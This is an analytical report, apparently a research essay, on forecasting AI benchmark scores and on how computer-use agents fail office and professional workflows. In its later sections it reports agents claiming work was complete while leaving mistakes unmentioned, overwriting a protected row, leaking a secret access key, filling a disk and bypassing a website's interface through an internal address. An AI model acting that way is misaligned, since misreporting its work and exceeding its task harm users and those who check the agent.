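
That miss is only 2.2 points, but about 70% of the expected improvement didn't appear. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, even if it shows objects from several categories. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels from people and found that the best models predicted them better than the original labels did. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the original labels were wrong. Above about 90% accuracy, a model could raise its score mainly by learning the original labellers' habits.

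Both studies appeared before 2023, so a forecaster could have added a ceiling in time. The forecaster still couldn't have known its exact height, because a model can match a wrong label by making the same mistake as the person who chose it.

### ARC-AGI-1: five slow years and one fast month

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best competition entry scored 20% in 2020 and 33% at the end of 2023. At that pace, the record would have reached about 37% at the end of 2024 and passed 75% in 2033.

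In November 2024 the record reached 55.5%, mainly because teams began training their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test. Chollet and colleagues wrote that the benchmark was unbeaten as of 5 December. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and 87.5% for a version that used 172 times as much compute. The competition's grand prize target was 85%.

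The extra compute explains little of the jump, since the cheaper version scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Using 172 times as much compute, or 7.4 doublings, added 0.81 in log-odds, or 0.11 per doubling. That is close to the 0.1 per doubling that Simular got by running its computer-use agent several times. ARC Prize credits the jump to a new method, in which the model searches through possible lines of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize didn't have a version without that training to compare it with.

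There had been signs that the slow years didn't reflect a hard limit. Chollet and colleagues note that combining all the 2020 entries would have given 49%, more than twice the best single entry. In September 2024, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18%. Extending a curve from GPT-4o in May through o1-preview gives 41% for late December. That is still far too low, but much closer than the flat line extrapolated from earlier language models.

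The released o3 was also weaker than the preview. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that it scored 53.0% at medium effort in May 2025. A forecast of the best publicly available model for early 2025 would therefore have looked much better than a forecast of the best result any laboratory had demonstrated.

### FrontierMath: a steep climb without a bend

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised set of the problems.

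The rise between those two numbers does not look like a jump once the scores in between are included. Epoch AI recorded 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Extending a straight line from July through January gives 66% for September, while a logistic curve gives 89%. The logistic forecast was off by nine points, on a test where each problem is worth more than two points. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5, a model from June, at 87.8%. A curve from the launch score to that one gives 96.5% for September, within one or two points of the actual result.

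At launch, a forecaster had no trend to extrapolate, and 5% on a small test is only two or three problems. Six months later, whether a forecast was useful depended on whether it used a straight line or a logistic curve. Revising the problem set made the scores less comparable, but that can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

FrontierMath also shows that benchmark scores can rise quickly at a steady growth rate. Tier 4 scores gained an average of 0.48 in log-odds a month, while the best single models on OSWorld gained 0.15 a month between June 2025 and August 2026. If computer-use scores suddenly started rising at FrontierMath's rate, the change would look like a jump, although scores on another benchmark have already grown that fast.

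### ARC-AGI-3: the harness and the scoring formula

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, March 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals. People could solve all of the games, while leading AI models scored well under 1%. By September, ARC Prize had recorded scores of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with another.

The scoring formula makes weak results look weaker. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the score depends on the square of an agent's efficiency. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 is 10% efficient but scores 1%. The last column below shows the square root of each score, which is the agent's efficiency if it finished every level at the same relative speed. Agents leave some levels unfinished, so the column is only a rough guide.

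| Date in 2026 | System | Harness | Score | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 0.37% | 6% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, new prompt | 1.5% | 12% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | 28% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | 55% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | 79% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% | 100% |

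A logistic curve fitted to the March and June scores predicts less than 10% for early September. One fitted to the June score and the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) predicts 84%. Two forecasters using this method less than two months apart would therefore have disagreed by about 75 points. The spring scores provided little basis for a forecast, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports only 0.43% and 0.18%. The June record also isn't quite comparable with earlier ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* explains that ARC Prize had changed the prompt and would not retest the six earlier models because it would cost about $40,000.

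The last two rows differ only in how ARC Prize ran the same model. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. Under the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7%, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

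The harness accounts for 37 of the 70 points between Opus 5's score in July and Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI argues that the adapter's settings match how people use its models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize had kept one bare harness for every developer to make comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but its *Results* lists 30.16% for Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without naming the harness. A trend line fitted to that column would count the gain from the harness as an improvement in the model.

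On 29 July, five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Anyone predicting the highest published score could have allowed for a similar gain.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then rose sharply.

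Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Such scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as in the earlier example of a workflow with 27 checkpoints. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's improvement on arithmetic looked smooth. They also pointed out that a small test can miss a low success rate. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred problems.

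A smooth curve seen afterwards doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the jump. A forecaster needs a measure that moves early and a reliable way to convert it into the score that people care about. Later work has had mixed success:

- Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let small models try a problem up to many thousands of times, which makes very low success rates measurable. From these rates they predicted a larger model's coding score almost exactly before training it.
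- Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on the task in question. In some cases this let them predict whether a model with up to four times as much training compute would show the ability.
- Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds on some tasks even with smooth metrics. Performance stayed at chance until a model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level.
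- Schaeffer and a larger group returned to the question in 2024 and found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one.

A smoother measure can fail to predict whether web agents complete tasks. *WebChoreArena* records both whether an agent reached the page it needed and whether it finished the task. On the shopping site, GPT-4o reached the right page in 81.1% of tasks and GPT-5 in 83.2%, but GPT-4o completed 4.3% of tasks and GPT-5 completed 43.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page slightly more often than GPT-5 but completed 31.6%. All three models usually reached the right page, so this measure gave almost no information about how well they did the counting, filtering and remembering that came afterwards.

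Repeated sampling could work better for computer use because it measures success on the whole task, but its cost limits it to short tasks. Measuring a success rate near one in a thousand takes thousands of attempts. At Claude Opus 4.8's $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, even a thousand attempts at a single workflow would cost $72,000.

### Which changes a forecaster can see coming

| Cause | Cases | What a forecaster could check beforehand |
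|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or grading | WebArena, ImageNet | A sample of failed items |
| Known ceiling | FrontierMath after September 2026 | The distance to 100% |
| Lost interest | WebArena, probably telephone speech | Which developers still submit results |
| New method | Telephone speech after 2011, ARC-AGI-1 | Early results on small or related tests |
| Changed metric or harness | ARC-AGI-3 | One model's scores under both conditions |

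Bad labels are the easiest cause of a flattened curve to find. *WebChoreArena* estimated a ceiling on scores from a reading of only 229 failed tasks, and that ceiling greatly improves the forecast for a year later. The check works best once agents are strong, because most of a weak agent's failures are its own mistakes. On OSWorld 2.0, where the best recorded systems still fail more than half of the workflows, an audit of failures would miss many faults that no agent has yet got far enough to expose.

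A long gap between records on a benchmark is weak evidence of a plateau if the strongest new models haven't been tested on it. Developers' loss of interest is visible in the list of models tested before it is obvious in the scores. OSWorld 2.0 doesn't have this problem yet, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported results on it in the second half of 2026.

New methods are much harder to anticipate. Neural networks did well on a small collection of sentences read aloud in 2009, two years before the breakthrough on phone calls. The rise of o1-preview was a similar hint. But many promising results on small tests aren't followed by larger gains, and no one could have predicted the date or size of the gain from either hint. A forecaster can allow for this by raising the upper end of the range, especially for tests that people find easy but agents fail.

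### Remembered cases are a biased sample

All of these benchmarks are famous partly because their scores did something surprising. Benchmarks whose scores rose steadily rarely get an article of their own, so the share of curves here that flattened or jumped can't be used to estimate how often benchmark curves do so in general. Tesla's self-driving record is a milder example of the same problem. It is easy to remember as a failure of extrapolation, although its measured progress was slow and fairly steady.

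For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the broadest count, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Many benchmarks moved quickly towards saturation, many others never attracted much use, and gains often came in bursts with no sign of them in earlier scores. Plateaus and jumps are therefore both common enough to plan for. However, the data came from published records, so a plateau could mean either that systems had stopped improving or that nobody had reported a new result.

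In a 2026 study, Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly saturated. They chose the benchmarks more systematically than someone listing examples from memory would. But they assessed each benchmark at a single point in time and did not fit a curve to early scores and check it against later ones, so a saturated benchmark may have followed a logistic curve throughout.

Backtests that choose their benchmarks and cut-off dates in advance are a better guide to ordinary errors than the cases here. When Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated scores on six text benchmarks from release dates, the typical error was 12.5 points. The errors here were 22 points for WebArena without a ceiling, 38 for the cheaper version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, and 53 for ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness when forecast from June. They are larger partly because the cases were chosen for being dramatic, and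 partly because more time passed between the last fitted score and the outcome, with a gap of 21 months for WebArena and as little as two months in the backtest.

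## How human forecasters did

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded to the survey, which asked them to predict the best OSWorld score as of 31 December 2025. The best score in late 2024 was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest, the actual best score was 72.6%.

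AI Digest recruited most respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' median forecast for OSWorld was almost 13 points too low, although a group with those views might have been expected to guess too high.

Respondents with high forecasts tended to think that developers could remove the remaining obstacles in OSWorld with more engineering time, while those with low forecasts tended to think that the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models did badly. Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew that when the survey ran.

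### Which score counted

Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5, and corrected it to 72.6% after publication. The new figure matches the December 2025 score of Agent S3, the framework that ran each task ten times and used a judge model to choose one run. Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, resolved to the band from 70% to 80%. A trader there quoted 72.5% from AI Digest's own results page, and that figure differs from Epoch AI's 72.6% only by a rounding error.

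The survey's rules, which the market reproduces, allow any harness but forbid a system to try a task several times and keep the run that the official grader scores highest. Agent S3 complies because its judge has no access to the official grade. The rules also forbid spending more on computation than a person would be paid for the same work, and a stricter referee could have rejected the score on that basis. Ten runs with GPT-5 cost $7 to $9 per task, and the median task takes a person two minutes, so the computation costs at least $210 per hour of human work. Some tasks take longer, but even at five minutes each the cost would be at least $84 an hour.

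The question was also about the original OSWorld, while the 72.6% comes from the version XLANG Lab repaired in July 2025. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, told the traders during 2025 that the answer should be the best available estimate for the original test, but AI Digest eventually accepted scores from the repaired one. The traders' comparison suggests that the repair raised some scores and lowered others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from at most 28% to about 36%, while OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent fell from 36% to about 31%.

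Which forecasters look good depends on these choices. The table compares the survey with the June 2025 median on Metaculus, a site where people post and update forecasts.

| Score that counts | Outcome | Survey median, 60% | Metaculus median, 72.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of any kind | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 0.3 points too low |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the first resolution | 66.3% | 6.3 points too low | 6.0 points too high |
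| Best single model on the official board | 62.9% | 2.9 points too low | 9.4 points too high |

The question was about the best result by any method, so the first row is correct if Agent S3 met the cost rule. But the two groups did equally well under the first resolution, and their forecasts did not change when Epoch AI corrected the figure.

### Small crowds with newer information

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 72.3% from only 11 forecasters. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. The median barely moved over the year. It was 70.8% in February 2025, with ten forecasters, and the last estimate was 71.9%, with 12.

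The sweepstakes version of the Manifold market produced a similar forecast, with an implied median of roughly 74%. Manifold closed its sweepstakes markets in February 2025, which froze the odds at 21% for a score between 70% and 80%, 24% for the band above and 18% for the band below. The play-money market stayed open, and its traders ended up giving the correct band an 83% chance. By then they knew nearly all of the year's scores, so their remaining doubt was probably about which scores AI Digest would accept.

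The small crowds had one clear advantage over the survey, which closed three days before OpenAI announced that its Computer-Using Agent had scored 38.1%. A logistic curve through OSWorld's launch score and the 24.5% reached in December 2024 gives 54% for the end of 2025. Replacing the 24.5% with January's 38.1% raises that to 79%. The survey and Metaculus forecasts were both between these two values, the survey near the lower one and Metaculus nearer the upper one. Much of the gap between them could therefore come from the new score rather than a difference in skill. The lower curve is also sensitive to dates, since moving the 24.5% two months earlier raises its forecast to 70%.

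### Errors in points, errors in months and intervals

The simplest way to score a forecast is by its error in percentage points, preferably compared with the error of a naive baseline. A forecast that OSWorld scores would stay at 24.5% would have missed by 48.1 points. The survey's median forecast missed by 12.6 points, about a quarter as much.

Forecast error measured in percentage points can mislead, because a small gap near the top of a test may take a long time to close, while a large gap in the middle, where scores rise quickly, may last only weeks. Measuring error in months avoids this by comparing the date in the forecast with the date the record first reached the predicted score. If systems of any kind count, the record passed 60% on 4 August 2025, so the survey's forecast was almost five months too late. It passed 72.3% on 11 December, so the Metaculus median was off by less than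 three weeks. If only single models on the official leaderboard count, the survey was two months too late and the Metaculus median almost four months too early.

A range needs a different score, because a forecaster can always capture the outcome by making the range wide enough. One standard rule penalises both width and misses. For a range from l to u that should hold the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is:

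(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the range holds it)

Lower scores are better. For a range covering the middle half of a forecast, α is 0.5, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds four to the penalty. The Metaculus range contained the outcome and was 19.4 points wide, so its penalty is 19.4. A narrower range of 60% to 70% would have missed by 2.6 points and received a penalty of 10 + 4 × 2.6 = 20.4. The two penalties are nearly equal, even though only the Metaculus range contained the outcome.

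In the survey, 127 people gave a valid 80% range for OSWorld, and 85.8% of those ranges contained the outcome. This looks well calibrated, if slightly too cautious. However, Epoch AI's appendix still gives the outcome as 66.3%, so the share may be different for the corrected score. All 127 ranges were also for the same outcome, which makes them closer to one test than to 127. Several questions together are a better test of calibration. Across the five benchmarks in the survey, the share of ranges that contained the outcome was between 70.0% and 87.0%. For the revenue of AI companies, it was 57.7%, far below the 80% that the forecasters intended.

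### Why one accurate median is weak evidence

The forecasters who did well on OSWorld also answered other questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. It lists their median forecasts from February 2025, each based on 8 to 12 people.

| Question for the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
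| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30.4 billion |

Metaculus's forecast for OSWorld was within two points of the actual score, but it missed SWE-bench Verified by 8 points and Cybench by 12. Its average error on the three benchmarks was 7.3 points, against 13.2 for the survey. Its revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure. The benchmark lead is real, but it is based on three questions about the same year, and the Metaculus forecasters had seen several more weeks of news than the survey respondents.

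A single accurate forecast is weak evidence that a group forecasts well, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a mediocre group's errors have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, about the typical error of curves extrapolated from release dates, and a good group's errors are half as large. The mediocre group will land within two points of the outcome about 13% of the time and the good group about 25%, so a forecast that close only doubles the odds that the group is good. If ten mediocre groups answer the question, the chance that at least one lands that close is about 74%.

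The survey's FrontierMath forecast is an even better example of a lucky median. The median was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score was about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined median was accurate because the survey happened to include a mix of earlier and later forecasts whose errors offset each other.

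The survey's root-mean-square error was 12.3 points across the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Pimpale and colleagues' curves based on release date had almost the same error, 12.5 points, on different tests and mostly over shorter periods. The survey respondents may deserve some credit for matching that while forecasting a year ahead. But there is no sign that a crowd of informed people can forecast a benchmark score a year ahead to within a few points.

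### A forecast built from task length

In mid-2025, when the best OSWorld score was 45%, a commenter on an online forum forecast a score of 80% by the end of the year. In a sample of 73 published example tasks, the 45th-percentile task by length took about 27 actions. The commenter assumed that the length of task agents could solve would double every three months, as it seemed to be doing in some other fields. Two doublings would bring it to about 100 actions, and roughly 80% of the sample tasks were shorter than that. The commenter thought the forecast sounded high, and it turned out to be about seven points too high.

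The conversion from task length to success rate assumed too sharp a cutoff. It assumed that agents would pass every task below 27 actions and fail every task above it, so raising the cutoff to 100 actions would add all the tasks in between. Real agents fail some short tasks and pass some long ones. METR's curve is more gradual, with each doubling of the time horizon adding 0.6 to the log-odds of success. On that curve, a score of 45% rises to 73% after two doublings, which almost exactly matches the outcome.

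The closeness is partly luck. If the horizon had doubled every four months instead, the same calculation would give 67%. Another commenter used that slower rate, put the horizon at about eight minutes by December, and still expected more than 80%, because most OSWorld tasks take people less than three minutes. With the gentler curve and the earlier task length of 2.8 minutes, an eight-minute horizon gives a success rate of 71%. Both commenters made reasonable guesses about how fast agents would improve, but lost much of their accuracy when converting the horizon into a success rate.

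Action counts are also a poor basis for such forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that only about 12% of OSWorld tasks need more than 20 steps, whereas more than half of the commenter's sample needed more than 27 actions. The two counts probably measure different things, such as the steps a task requires and the steps someone recorded. On Epoch AI's count, raising the limit from 27 to 100 actions could have added at most 12 points, so the forecast would have been far too low. Epoch AI doesn't expect task length to explain much of the difference between models on OSWorld.

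### The computer-use forecasts in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI development that ends in superhuman systems. It forecasts in two footnotes that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and that Agent-1, a fictional model released in early 2026, would score 80%.

The first forecast came true late. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, took the deadline to be August. It found Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62% on 29 September and Agent S3 at 70% on 3 October, and concluded that the scenario was about a month ahead of reality. Commenters replied that a month is a large error for a forecast only four or five months old. The record passed 65% six months after the scenario was published. If the deadline was the end of August, five months after publication, progress ran at about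 83% of the predicted pace. The figure is 67% for a deadline at the start of August and 50% for the end of June, the most literal reading of "mid-2025".

The second forecast was closer. By 20 April 2026, a single model, Holo3, had passed 80% on the official board with a score of 80.4%. If "early 2026" ends in March, this was about three weeks late over a year, so progress ran at 95% of the predicted pace. However, Holo3 is a specialised model, while the fictional Agent-1 was supposed to be good at many things.

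In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on its scenario's measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Its largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it had predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. It assessed the passage on computer-use agents qualitatively and judged that it had held up. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could book a trip, and few people used them.

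Their later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raises the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from their removal of the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench Verified miss. Because the two percentages cover different sets of predictions, the increase alone doesn't show that events were moving closer to the story's predictions.

It is also unclear whether a scenario should be scored as a forecast. One author commented under the outside review that the scenario ran faster than their median expectation. Another commenter explained that such stories tend to run fast because the writer gives every step its most likely duration. The total then comes out too short, since a step can take much longer than expected but can't take less than no time. This matters little for a benchmark score a few months away, but much more for the later chapters, where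 each event depends on many earlier ones.

### When forecasters expected too little

The best-known early underestimate comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI models would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%. It rose to 50.3%, a score they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%.

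The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which appeared in the last days of June. If it had appeared a week later, the forecasters would have looked much better, although their understanding of the technology would have been just as wrong. They overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture, expecting 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%.

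The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which answers new questions in monthly surveys and so should yield a longer record than a single tournament.

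The AI Digest survey only partly fits this pattern of underestimates. Its median forecast was too low on OSWorld and Cybench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly exact on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, at 1.1 against an actual score of 1.13. The most likely reason is that its respondents followed AI closely and expected a great deal from it, which brought them nearer to the truth than forecasters chosen for their skill in other subjects. Within the survey, however, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance.

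Individual forecasters also erred in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Most of her benchmark forecasts would have been worse if she had added a fixed number of points to each one on the grounds that people usually expect too little from AI.

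Longer records are harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate could be excellent if the predictions were bold or poor if they were safe, and readers can't tell which without a probability for each prediction.

### Forecasts that are still open

In January, Cotra forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 on 31 December 2026, which is still a few weeks away. Epoch AI's straight line gives almost the same value, 168.8, for early December. None of her forecasts for that date names a computer-use benchmark, but if the recent relationship between the index and OSWorld-Verified continues from Claude Fable 5's score, an index of 169 would correspond to about 91% on OSWorld-Verified for a single model.

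She predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported for software tasks by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that within two months, by early March, this forecast looked clearly too conservative. In 2025, she had instead been too optimistic about most benchmarks.

She also made forecasts about errands an agent would have to do largely at a computer. She gave about an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests within a budget, including invitations, replies and food orders. She thought it would probably still be unable to organise a wedding for 100. These errands are closer to useful work than benchmark tasks are, but they are harder to grade. Where no one can run a direct test, she plans to rely on the judgment of people who know the systems well.

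A question about OSWorld 2.0 at the end of 2027 would need more precise wording than the OSWorld question. It should specify binary completion, the August 2026 task release, whether frameworks count, and what happens if XLANG Lab changes the tasks again. It should also set a limit in dollars per workflow, because a limit based on human wages was open to dispute even for two-minute tasks. Forecasters should give a range as well as a median. Because the best published binary scores are already above 40%, they should also say when they expect agents to pass 50%, 75% and 90%, so that a scorer can measure the error in months as well as in points.

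## From test scores to harder tasks and real work

An employer with a perfect forecast of an agent's score on OSWorld 2.0 would still be unsure how much work to give it, because its success depends heavily on the kind of task. In results from late 2026, the best agents made almost no mistakes on office tasks in familiar programs, which suggests that basic computer operation is solved, but they failed more often than they succeeded on long professional tasks.

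### Office tasks from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. For each task, the agent gets a short brief and the files it needs. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through the browser, mainly by clicking and typing. It can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code, because Office draws them as a picture. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

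GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. This is their average partial score, not the share of tasks they finished. Opus lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Those two tasks also account for more than 90% of the points Astra lost, and Astra scored 99.9% on the other 50. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, such as removing shortcuts, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models.

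Most of the remaining errors come from misreading the screen. In an audit of seven models, misreadings caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Five of the seven, including Opus and Terra, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Finding the right place to click was one of the main problems when OSWorld launched in 2024, so this is a large improvement, at least for software whose screen stays still.

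Agents rarely report the mistakes they leave behind. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. A user therefore can't rely on the agent's report to decide which files to check. The figure doesn't measure how many mistakes agents noticed and corrected before finishing, since those lost no points.

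Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models tools to run code and view images. The top models scored two or three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. Terra's average cost per attempt fell from 17 cents to 9, and Opus's from $2.90 to 94 cents. A company that can give an agent direct access to its files has little reason to pay for it to work through a screen. The ability to use a screen matters most for programs that agents can't access any other way.

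### How agents fail long workflows

*OSWORLD 2.0*, from June 2026, describes mistakes that perfect clicking wouldn't prevent. In one workflow, the agent records approved purchases in a spreadsheet. While it is busy with a different request, a colleague posts a new rule in the chat, and a later message revises the budget and the choice of vendor. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval.

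Other agents guessed when they should have asked the user. In a visa workflow, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of requesting the missing financial evidence. Agents also dropped requirements stated at the start, such as a file format or naming rule. In the ExpenseFlow claim, an agent read the rules and compared the charges with the bank's records, but still submitted incorrect details.

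About 10% of the agents' effort went into checking results and less than 7% into recovering from mistakes and repairing them. So little repair would be fine if the agents made few mistakes, but they left most workflows unfinished and sometimes noticed a problem without changing their plan. A similar pattern appears in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the audit of recorded failures on five benchmarks. Among the failures that were real, errors in planning and checking outnumbered errors in clicking and finding things on the screen.

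Even among workflows that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, agents averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11.1%. This is weak evidence about the best agents, because the average covers five models, some much weaker than the best, and the percentages imply a group of only nine or 18 workflows. Still, agents struggled with things people do without thinking, such as closing the moving pop-up.

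Some agents also caused harm that the success rate doesn't measure. One uploaded a project that still contained a secret access key to a code-hosting site. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

Newer models may do better on several of these points. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and at taking in new requirements without dropping earlier ones. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%. OpenAI reported these results itself in a launch announcement.

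### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional work in which agents can use code, files and the web as well as graphical programs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. The tasks include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and finding out why a payment system keeps failing. Scripts compare each result with a hidden reference answer.

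Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November, completing 45.9% of the tasks. By early December, the summary of other benchmarks on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page had GPT-6.2 Astra in front at 47.5%. The three models with the top score on the office tasks also took this test:

| Model | Office tasks, partial score | Agents' Last Exam, partial score | Agents' Last Exam, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
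| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 71.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 69.8% | 41.8% |

The 98% includes partial credit, so comparing it with the last column exaggerates the difference. When both scores include partial credit, the gap is 25 to 28 points instead of about 55. That is still large, and clicking errors can't explain much of it, because all three models ran in coding harnesses. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, so the test measures professional skill more than computer use.

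OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 59.3% on the original version of this benchmark, but Snorkel AI records a pass rate of 34.2%. OpenAI's figure is probably a partial score.

### The argument that larger models are a dead end

In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* argued that larger models and more tokens would not produce good computer-use agents. The start-up is building a different kind of agent, so it would benefit if readers agreed.

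Steelman Labs observes that agents often avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that handles bookings and sent the reservation there directly. The company thinks agents do this because working from still screenshots makes them too slow to operate a changing screen as a person can. A larger model would have the same problem, and the workaround takes more computation than the click it replaces. The company proposes having a large model do the planning and a separate, faster one control the mouse and keyboard.

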